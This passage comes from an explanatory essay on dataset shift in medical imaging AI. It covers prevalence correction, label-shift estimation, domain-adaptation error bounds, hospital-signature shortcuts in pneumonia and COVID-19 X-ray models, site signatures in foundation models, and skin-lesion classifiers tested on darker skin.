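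Researchers call the missing condition overlap, or common support. It requires every kind of input at the site to have some chance of appearing in the development data. For prevalence shift, Lipton and colleagues require the same of labels, so their method doesn't work if a disease has no examples in the training data. Castro and colleagues likewise warn that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training environment. A model may still do well on such variation, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as night images from another fleet or a test at the site.

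A developer who knows how common the unseen cases are can calculate bounds on the model's overall success rate. If a share s of the site's cases is of an unseen kind and the model succeeds on a share a of the rest, the overall rate lies between (1 − s)a, if it fails on every unseen case, and (1 − s)a + s, if it succeeds on all of them. For the detector that finds 96% of signs by day, the range is 48% to 98% at a site where half the images are from the night. If only 2% were, the range would be 94% to 96%. A small share of unseen cases could therefore be acceptable in an assurance case about average performance, though perhaps not in one about safety at night.

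### Correcting for a new prevalence

Positive predictive value falls as prevalence falls, as in the earlier wrist example. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 79% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)) at a site with 30% prevalence, and 8% (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099)) at a site with 1% prevalence.

If the developer knows the new site's prevalence and nothing else has changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. When prevalence falls from 30% to 1%, the odds of disease fall from 30:70 to 1:99, a factor of about 42, so the developer converts each predicted probability to odds and divides by 42. A calibrated probability of 90% at the first site becomes about 17.5% at the second. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a threshold chosen for the old probabilities may need to change.

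Often nobody knows the prevalence at the site. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled site data. If P(x | y) is fixed, the model treats each class as it did before, so its sensitivity and specificity carry over. Call the prevalence at the site π. The share r of site cases that the model flags is then

r = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

and therefore

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

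With more than two labels, the developer does the same by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label.

Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For some months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Suppose in both months it catches half of all pneumonias and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 patients without the disease. In August its misses and false alarms roughly cancel, so the share of patients it flags is about the share who have pneumonia. In January, a flag rate of 5% implies that about 10% of patients have pneumonia.

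This works even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as it can distinguish between the classes. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the divisor is 0.8, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the prevalence. If both were 55%, the error would be ten points. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the method with a maximum-likelihood alternative that treats the model's probabilities as the true ones and therefore depends on their accuracy.

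After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had published an earlier form of the correction by 1966. Even public health researchers do not seem to use such corrections routinely, according to *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025), a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys.

The correction can make the model's probabilities less accurate if something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 10% but a new scanner lowers the model's specificity from 90% to 80%. The model now flags 27% of patients instead of 18%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 21%. A developer who adjusted the probabilities to fit that estimate would raise them all, even though prevalence had not changed.

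Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that distinguishes these situations without site labels. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples a reference set to match, and compares the resampled images with those from the site. If they match, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they differ, the images themselves have changed, and comparing the model's outputs indicates whether prevalence has changed too. On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 test images and 95% of the time with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified simultaneous changes in prevalence and images 85% of the time.

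These results are useful, especially since monitoring the model's outputs alone caught only a quarter of the scanner changes in a test on 250 mammography exams. But the team created the shifts by resampling labelled collections. The method can also attribute a shift only to prevalence, to the inputs or to both. If a clinic starts to label the same images differently, neither the images nor the model's outputs change, so the method cannot detect the new labelling.

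### A bound on error at the site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a guarantee that does not require either factor to stay fixed. The developer has labelled data from a source (the development data) and only unlabelled data from a target (the site). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a chosen class satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ div + 4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

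The left side, e_T(h), is the model's error at the target. The terms on the right are:

- e_S(h), its error at the source, which an internal test estimates.
- ½ div, a measure of how different the inputs are. For any two models in the class, one can compare how often they disagree on the source sample with how often they disagree on the target sample. This term is the largest such difference, and it needs no labels.
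- The square-root term, an allowance for chance in the unlabelled samples. Here m is the number of inputs from each place and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.
- λ, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model in the class could achieve.

The third term, which allows for chance, can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. A linear classifier with 100 features has a VC dimension of 101. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each place and δ = 0.05, the term is about 1.8. With a million inputs from each place, it is still about 0.22.

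More data would not help a developer estimate λ unless it included target labels, because λ includes an error at the target. Suppose the hospital and the clinic had identical collections of wrist images but labelled 10% of them differently. The divergence would be zero, but no model could agree with both sets of labels. Any model's two error rates would therefore add up to at least 10%, and λ would be at least 0.10. A developer could not detect this disagreement from the unlabelled images. A developer with enough labelled target cases to estimate λ could use them to measure e_T(h) directly, which would make the bound unnecessary.

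Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the relevant case, which is reasonable for some tasks. Their example is a spam filter that moves to a new user, where they assume that people generally agree about what is spam. An assurance case that relies on the bound should list a small λ as an assumption.

Most later bounds have the same problem. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25, of which 22 contain at least one term that cannot be estimated without target labels. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds for neural networks on images of digits and on X-rays, where both covariate shift and overlap held. All four bounds on the error rate were above 100%, too high to be informative. Some became informative when the researchers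 used part of the training data to tighten them, but the guarantees still assumed covariate shift, which the researchers note cannot be verified statistically.

### The wrist model when several things change

The wrist model's move from the hospital to the clinic is harder to describe with these terms. At the clinic, 2% of patients have a fracture, compared with 10% at the hospital, and a third arrive in splints. Suppose also that the hospital confirms its labels with a later scan, while the clinic uses a doctor's reading of the first X-ray.

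No single type of shift describes the move between the hospital and the clinic. A splint changes the image but not the bone, so it looks like acquisition shift. But perhaps ambulance crews near the hospital splint only the worst injuries, while staff near the clinic splint every sore wrist. The same image of a splinted wrist would then imply a different probability of fracture at each site. That is formally a change in P(y | x), as in concept shift, although nobody's concept of a fracture has changed. The labels differ too, because editing the X-ray could change the clinic's label but not the hospital's. By the test of Castro and colleagues, the image therefore causes the label at the clinic, while the label causes the image at the hospital.

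Suppose the developer nevertheless claims that only prevalence differs. Sensitivity and specificity should then remain at 90%, which gives the positive predictive value of about 16% calculated earlier. But suppose also that a third of patients with fractures and a third of those without have splints, and that the model flags nothing under a splint. Among 1,000 patients, it then finds about 12 of the 20 fractures and flags about 65 of the 980 sound wrists, so its positive predictive value is still about 16%. A clinic that checked only this value would see no problem, although the model missed about eight fractures instead of two.

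The prevalence formula would expose the problem here, but only by luck. The model flags 7.8% of patients, fewer than expected from false alarms alone, so the formula returns an impossible prevalence of minus 3%. If 10% of the clinic's patients had fractures, the model would flag about 12% of patients and the formula would return a plausible but wrong prevalence of 3%.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the simpler shifts, and called them impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and *dashi* (2026), a paper about software for characterising dataset shift, describes covariate and concept shifts as normally related. None of the three supports its view with a count. Still, moving a model to another hospital usually changes the patients, equipment and staff at once,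 which favours the view that joint shifts are common.

Correcting for joint shifts can also be possible when their structure is known. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) uses a weight with one factor for the inputs and another for the outcome, which allows for covariate shift and prevalence shift together. The clinic could similarly record who has a splint, and the developer could correct for prevalence separately in patients with and without one. However, a hospital test set of 100 fractures would probably include only one with a splint, which is too little data for this correction, and the hospital and clinic would still have to agree on their labels.

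### The claim that only prevalence differs

A developer who claims that only prevalence differs between the hospital and the clinic is also claiming that the broken wrists at both sites are alike in everything that affects the image, including severity, patient age, hand position, X-ray machine and splints. The same must be true of the unbroken wrists, and the labels must mean the same thing at both sites. If all this is true, the model will have the same sensitivity and specificity at both sites for every threshold, and the same AUC.

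Studies of ordinary diagnostic tests suggest that sensitivity and specificity often change with prevalence. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* analysed 23 meta-analyses, containing 416 studies, and found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of the meta-analyses. In another large sample, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Prevalence itself may not be the cause. Where fewer people are ill, the illness is often milder and harder to detect, and the healthy people have fewer symptoms that could be mistaken for it. A test developed in secondary care should therefore have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it for screening in primary care (*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

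The resulting errors can go in both directions. Suppose the move from 30% to 1% prevalence also lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75% and raises specificity from 90% to 95%. The positive predictive value is then 13%, better than the 8% that the prevalence correction predicts. But the model misses one ill patient in four instead of one in ten.

Claiming instead that only the mix of inputs differs is no safer for the wrist model. That claim requires a faint line on an X-ray to indicate a fracture equally often at both sites. Doctors decide whom to X-ray partly on information not in the image, such as how the patient fell and where it hurts. If doctors at the clinic order X-rays on weaker suspicion, the same faint line will indicate a fracture less often there.

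A developer can check part of the prevalence claim without labels. If the claim is true, the distribution of the model's scores at the site must be a mixture of its score distributions for broken and sound wrists in the development data. If no mixture fits, the claim is false, but a good fit does not prove it. Labelled cases from the site allow a more direct check. With 100 confirmed fractures from the clinic, a developer could easily tell the promised sensitivity of 90% from the true 61%, but at a prevalence of 2%, the clinic would have to X-ray about 5,000 patients to find that many.

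## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

The fourth premise of the representativeness argument is that held-out test results predict results at the deployment site. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested this on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had done so in radiology. Their best network scored much higher on held-out images than on images from a hospital system it had not been trained on. It had apparently learned, among other things, to identify which hospital an image came from.

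### Three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. It kept back a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used all the Indiana images as an external test. These are the AUCs:

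| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did significantly worse at the other hospital than at its own, but not significantly worse in Indiana. The network trained on both fell from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 in Indiana. The team also chose a threshold for each test set that would catch about 95% of pneumonias, as a screening service might. At these thresholds, the network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled test set but only 23% of those in Indiana.

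The bottom row of the table shows a second problem. The network scored 0.931 on the two training hospitals together, but only 0.733 on one and 0.805 on the other when they were tested separately. The pooled score therefore overstated the network's performance even at the hospitals that had supplied the training data.

### The hospital as a predictor of pneumonia

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of an image with pneumonia and an image without, that the network ranks correctly. The pooled AUC can exceed the AUC at both sites because it includes pairs of images from different sites. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without came from the NIH, so in roughly 73% of pairs the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH.

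Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, that are ranked correctly, with ties counting half. The rule is right on the 73% of pairs in which the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. It ties on the 25% in which both images are from the same hospital and is wrong on the remaining 2%, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861, which is higher than their best network's score at any single hospital, even though the rule uses nothing from the X-ray itself. The rule would be useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai because every patient there would get the same score.

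Given its published scores within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals' images can only have reached 0.931 overall by correctly ranking at least 97% of the pairs that matched a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Some of that success may not come from recognising the hospital. The network trained on Mount Sinai images alone could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at the NIH, yet it still ranked about 90% of these pairs correctly. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so they may have shown sicker lungs.

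The team trained a separate network to predict which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings, image processing and file compression could all leave traces that differ between hospitals.

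### Moving the pneumonia between hospitals

The three hospital systems differ in many ways besides prevalence, so comparing them directly cannot isolate its effect. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 1,000 of the 20,000 had pneumonia. In the balanced cohort, each hospital contributed 500 of these cases. In two mildly unbalanced cohorts, one hospital contributed 900 and the other 100, and in two extreme ones the split was 990 to 10. In every cohort, pneumonia was equally common in men and women.

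The team trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out images from the same cohort and on the Indiana images. The third column below shows the AUC of a prediction based only on the hospital, calculated from the two prevalences as the 0.86 above was.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
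| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the internal score was within 0.01 of the Indiana score. With the most extreme imbalance towards Mount Sinai, the internal score was 0.26 higher than the Indiana score. The internal score rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it can't have risen just because one hospital's cases were easier to recognise. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

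It is less certain whether the imbalance also made the networks perform worse in Indiana. The 95% confidence intervals for the Indiana AUC overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most imbalanced one. The team tested the gap between internal and external scores within each cohort, but not the differences among the Indiana scores.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

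An overfitted network has learned the noise in its training images. It does badly even on held-out images from the same hospital, so an internal test detects the problem. Zech and colleagues guarded against overfitting in the usual way, by ending training when performance on the tuning set stopped improving, and they reported results only for test images.

The hospital's signature appears in the training, tuning and test images and is associated with the same prevalence in all three, so it isn't noise in this sense. A network that uses it predicts better on held-out images, and a larger internal test set would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score. The inference in the fourth of the five premises failed because the mixture of hospitals in the test set did not match any place where a doctor would use the network.

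Collecting data from only one hospital may not avoid the problem. Another network identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner gave some information about the diagnosis.

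Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals there are wide, and this may be why the single-hospital networks showed no significant drop. Labelling also differed between sites. Human curators labelled the Indiana images from the radiologists' reports, while software extracted the labels at the other two sites. The Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia prevalence therefore reflects how the images were labelled, and some of the drop between sites may be due to annotation shift. The Indiana patients were also all outpatients. The engineered cohorts address the differences in prevalence but not the other differences between sites.

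### Shortcuts

Researchers call a clue like the hospital's signature a shortcut, meaning a feature the model uses that predicts the label in the development data but not reliably elsewhere. Ink drawn on the skin around a suspicious mole can be another. The term became common after Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that reliance on shortcuts underlies many failures of deep learning, and that psychologists, teachers and linguists know of related problems in other learners.

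Some shortcuts work at many hospitals but fail for the patients who most need a diagnosis. A pneumothorax is air trapped outside the lung, and doctors treat it with a chest tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the air. Such a network might do well on external tests at many hospitals if those tests included many treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss an untreated pneumothorax because there was no tube. An external test therefore needs patients like those the model will be used to diagnose, as well as data from a different hospital.

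### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, researchers built many models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The disease was new and few hospitals had large collections of images, so developers often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In those datasets, the source predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined what models learn from such data.

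Researchers at the Allen School trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a dataset assembled in the same way as those in the published papers. They then tested the networks on held-out images and on an external dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The Allen School (2021) reports that accuracy stayed high on the held-out images but was half as high on the external ones. The networks also did worse on external data after training on a second dataset, which came from a single region and which the researchers had expected to be less confounded. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they audited hundreds of models and that network design made little difference.

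The team then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted text markers, arrows and the corners of the image. These maps are only suggestive, because a region can be highlighted for many reasons, so the researchers also edited images. Swapping the written markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the networks' outputs, which is much more direct evidence that the networks were using the text.

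Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran an even simpler test, in which they swapped the sources of the positive and negative images. They had both kinds of image from a Spanish databank and from COVIDx, a popular collection drawn from six online repositories. They trained four networks on COVIDx positives and Spanish negatives, and these networks found 84% to 94% of the positives in a held-out test set of the same make-up. When they tested the networks on Spanish positives and COVIDx negatives, the networks found only 4% to 8% of the positives, whereas random guessing would have found half.

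In the opposite arrangement, with Spanish positives and COVIDx negatives in training, the networks still found 42% to 80% of the positives after the swap, but the published precision figures imply that they also flagged more than nine in ten of the negatives as positive. The results from both arrangements fit the explanation that the networks gave Spanish images the label that Spanish images had carried in training.

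Dhont and colleagues removed the text markers by setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero before training, but networks trained on COVIDx still scored far better on COVIDx than on the Spanish images. The remaining clue seems to have been overall brightness, contrast or noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this with networks that were each built to respond to one kind of clue. They detected usable differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

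One of those three was the Spanish databank. In the study by Dhont and colleagues, networks trained on both classes from it performed consistently, detecting 59% to 71% of positives internally and 57% to 72% on COVIDx. This seems to conflict with what DeGrave's team found for its single-region dataset, but images from one region can come from different sources, whereas the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same databank and the same few weeks of 2020. A sensitivity of about 65% is too low for screening, but the internal test was a good estimate of sensitivity on COVIDx.

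It is unclear how much harm these models did. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

### Site signatures in foundation models

Many newer imaging systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on a broad collection of images so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. This broad training might make hospital signatures less important. To check, researchers usually freeze the model, use it to turn each image into a list of numbers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the hospital from those numbers.

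Probes easily identify the medical centre from pathology models, which work on images of stained tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and could predict the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports 93% to 99% accuracy in predicting the centre for all but one of the ten. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the centres' signatures come from staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols.

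A successful probe shows only that a network encodes which hospital an image came from. The network's diagnosis need not depend on that information, just as a doctor's need not depend on recognising a colleague's handwriting on the request form. Zech's 99.9% has the same limitation, because it came from a network trained to identify hospitals, not the one trained to detect pneumonia. The evidence linking hospital recognition to pneumonia predictions came from the engineered cohorts.

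The 2025 study of ten pathology models provides part of this connection. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the errors came from images of other classes that shared the same medical centre. The study also introduced a robustness index, which compares how often an image's nearest neighbours in the model's representation share its biology against how often they share its hospital. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, meaning that neighbours shared biology more often than hospital. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured individual samples and found that even models with good typical scores had some samples in which the hospital dominated.

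Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three foundation models on brain MRI scans from many sites. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored about 0.9 at predicting the site. It did just as well on an untrained copy of the same network with random weights, and it scored 0.95 on the raw scan shrunk to a 12 × 12 × 12 grid. Pretraining had therefore not created the site signature, but a developer who probed only the finished model could easily have concluded that it had. Rahbar recommends repeating every probe on an untrained network and on the raw image.

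Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, asked whether models that carry a stronger dataset signature also transfer less well. They took scans from 17 public datasets and converted them into numbers using eight methods, including four foundation models. The task was to recognise the MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. Within a single dataset, accuracy was 84% to 97%. When they trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the seventeenth, accuracy fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight methods.

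The dataset's signature did not explain the failures. 3DINO, a model pretrained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, identified the dataset most accurately (95%) and also transferred best (72%). A copy with random weights was worse at both. The researchers also tried four methods of removing the signature from the representations. None of the 32 combinations of method and representation improved transfer significantly, and seven made it significantly worse.

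The study's explanation is geometric, with each scan treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. In every dataset, two types of scan form separate groups, but the direction from one group to the other differs between datasets. A boundary that separates the groups in 16 datasets can therefore cut through both groups in the next. The directions that distinguish datasets also carry some of the information about scan type, so deleting them removes that information too. The study used simple classifiers on frozen models, and retraining a whole model might give different results. Still, it is good evidence that developers should not judge a model's fitness for a new site by whether a probe can identify the old ones.

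### Adding more sites

The obvious remedy is to train on more hospitals, so that no single hospital's signature dominates. This may have helped in Zech's study, where the pooled network had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the two single-hospital networks, although with 39 cases the difference could be chance. Pooling clearly made the internal test less reliable.

Pooling datasets can also make a model worse. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, began with a classifier trained on exams from a Canadian breast screening programme. Its AUC was 0.737 on held-out exams from the same programme. They then added abnormal exams from two public collections, one Chinese and one made of digitised film, to the training data and tested on the same Canadian exams. The AUC fell to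 0.644 with the Chinese exams, 0.640 with the digitised film and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%, while specificity hardly changed. A probe could distinguish the three datasets almost perfectly, even though all the images had been processed identically.

This is a worst-case test of pooling. The two collections contain no normal screening exams, so every added image was a positive, and looking like scanned film became a perfect sign of abnormality. That clue was no help on the Canadian test exams, none of which were on film. But the shortcut may not be the whole explanation. The added cases were mostly obvious cancers, whereas screening finds subtle ones. The team also put exactly 20 positives in each training batch, so the outside cases presumably displaced many of the Canadian positives. Adding normal exams from the same outside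 clinics would have helped separate these causes.

Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, trained two networks to detect tumours in breast MRI, using tumour images from Duke University and tumour-free images from a second collection, fastMRI. On a third, independent collection, both networks classified almost every image as a tumour, and their accuracy was 50% and 53%. Dadrast and Usefi then added tumour-free images from Duke and tumour images from fastMRI, and changed nothing else in the training. Accuracy on the third collection rose to 85% and 89%.

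The improvement is large, probably because the second training set was the first to include tumour and tumour-free images from the same scanners, though it was also bigger. DeGrave and Janizek had likewise told Physics World that each institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases. Statistical corrections cannot replace such data when disease and source are perfectly associated, as Janizek told the Allen School, because no image then shows the disease without the source's signature. This is the overlap condition applied to combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

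Training on a variety of sites also seems to help foundation models, within limits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 pathology models, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. In Luu and Tuchinov's brain MRI study, the only two models that transferred clearly better than an untrained network had been pretrained on scans of many organs. The two pretrained specifically on brains did no better than the untrained network. With only two models in each group, breadth is a plausible but unproven explanation, and the advantage nearly vanished when the task was recognising the patient's sex.

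Where some overlap exists, developers can also rebalance the data by showing the network the rarer combinations more often. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that rebalancing worked better when combined with a training method that separates the diagnosis from the confounding feature within the network's representation. In their chest X-ray experiment the confounder was the patient's sex, so the result may not carry over to hospitals, whose signatures are spread over the whole image.

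Partial rebalancing can still be useful. In the mixed breast MRI data, 89% of the Duke training images still showed tumours, compared with 38% of those from fastMRI. Classifying images by source alone would have given an AUC of about 0.77 on the held-out images. Anyone who pools data can quickly calculate this figure from the counts for each site and report it alongside the model's AUC within each site. The networks still did well on the third collection, but a high score on the held-out images alone could not have shown that they would.

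## Skin lesion classifiers on new skin tones, cameras, markings and diseases

A program that classifies skin lesions from photographs can do badly at a new clinic if the patients have darker skin or different diseases, the staff use a different camera, or a surgeon has drawn on the skin before the photograph is taken. The second premise of the representativeness argument requires the description of the context to list every feature that affects performance. Dermatology is a good test of that premise because researchers disagree about which features matter most.

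Many of these programs classify lesions (abnormal patches or growths) as malignant or benign. When doctors are unsure about a lesion, they can take a biopsy, removing some tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope.

### Light and dark skin in the DDI dataset

For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset from Stanford clinic records from 2010 to 2020. It has 656 images, 171 of which show malignant lesions, and a biopsy result for every lesion. Clinic staff took the pictures from about 15 cm away, usually with a phone. Two dermatologists graded each patient's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

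The team tried to match each of 207 images of dark skin (types V and VI) with an image of light skin (types I and II) showing a lesion with the same diagnosis. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period. When no such match existed, the team accepted a similar kind of lesion, keeping the ratio of malignant to benign the same. The light group had 208 images, 49 of them malignant, and the dark group had 48 malignant images. The team did not match the other 241 images, which were of types III and IV.

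The team then tested three classifiers. ModelDerm is an online service whose developers trained it on white and Asian patients. The team trained the other two itself, on mostly white patients: DeepDerm, which follows a well-known 2017 design, and HAM 10000, which takes its name from the public dataset behind it. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs. These are the AUCs:

| | Original test | All DDI | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common diseases | Dark skin, common diseases |
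|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

At the thresholds chosen on their original data, ModelDerm detected 41% of cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. Both also had fewer false positives on dark skin. DeepDerm's specificity was 38% on light skin and 68% on dark skin, so it seems to have given lower scores to dark-skinned patients whether or not they had cancer. A separate threshold for dark skin could correct for that, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance at any threshold. HAM 10000 had the best AUC of the three but detected only 6% of all cancers in DDI, compared with 68% on its own test set, because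 its old threshold was far too high for the new images.

The last two columns complicate the comparison between light and dark skin. The matching balanced the ratio of malignant to benign lesions, but there were too few rare cancers on light skin to match those on dark skin. Of the 49 cancers in the light group, 42 were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. Only 16 of the 48 cancers in the dark group were common types, and the rest included lymphomas and cancers that had spread from other organs. Part of the performance gap between light and dark skin is therefore due to the larger share of rare diseases in the dark group.

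The published sensitivities give a rough estimate of that part's size. ModelDerm detected 4 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin and 2 of the 32 uncommon ones. If the dark group had contained the same proportion of common cancers as the light group, ModelDerm's sensitivity on dark skin would have been about 22% instead of 12%. This adjustment removes about a third of the gap for ModelDerm, but only about a seventh for DeepDerm. These fractions are very uncertain because there were so few cancers, but DeepDerm detected 30 of 42 common cancers on light skin and 5 of 16 on dark skin, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

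The dermatologists' AUC was also lower on dark skin. For common diseases this gap disappeared, but their sensitivity was still lower on dark skin (62% against 93%). Many developers use dermatologists' opinions of photographs as labels for training and testing, and those labels will be wrong more often for dark skin.

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the classifiers by continuing their training on 60% of the DDI images. They tested the classifiers on another 20% and repeated this with 20 random splits. The average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin for DeepDerm, and to 0.74 and 0.77 for HAM 10000. Fine-tuning closed the gap between the groups, which three training methods designed to even out performance had failed to do for DeepDerm without new images.

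It is less clear which property of the new images closed the gap. They showed dark skin, but also rare cancers, and they came from the same clinics and phones as the test images. HAM 10000 had previously been trained only on images from dermoscopes, hand-held magnifiers with their own light. Its AUC rose by 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin, so the change of camera can't have been the main reason. Skin tone and rare diseases both remain possible explanations.

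### Lesions that somebody decided to biopsy

The fall from about 0.9 to about 0.6 reflects how the lesions were selected as well as the move to new patients. Doctors rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless, so most of the benign lesions in DDI had raised concern.

Suppose a classifier ranks a cancer above an ordinary mole in 98% of pairs, but above a suspicious-looking benign lesion in only 65%. If nine in ten benign lesions in its original test set are ordinary moles and the rest look suspicious, its AUC is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.95. If a new test set includes only biopsied lesions, and all the benign ones look suspicious, its AUC is 0.65, even if the patients, cameras and diseases are otherwise the same.

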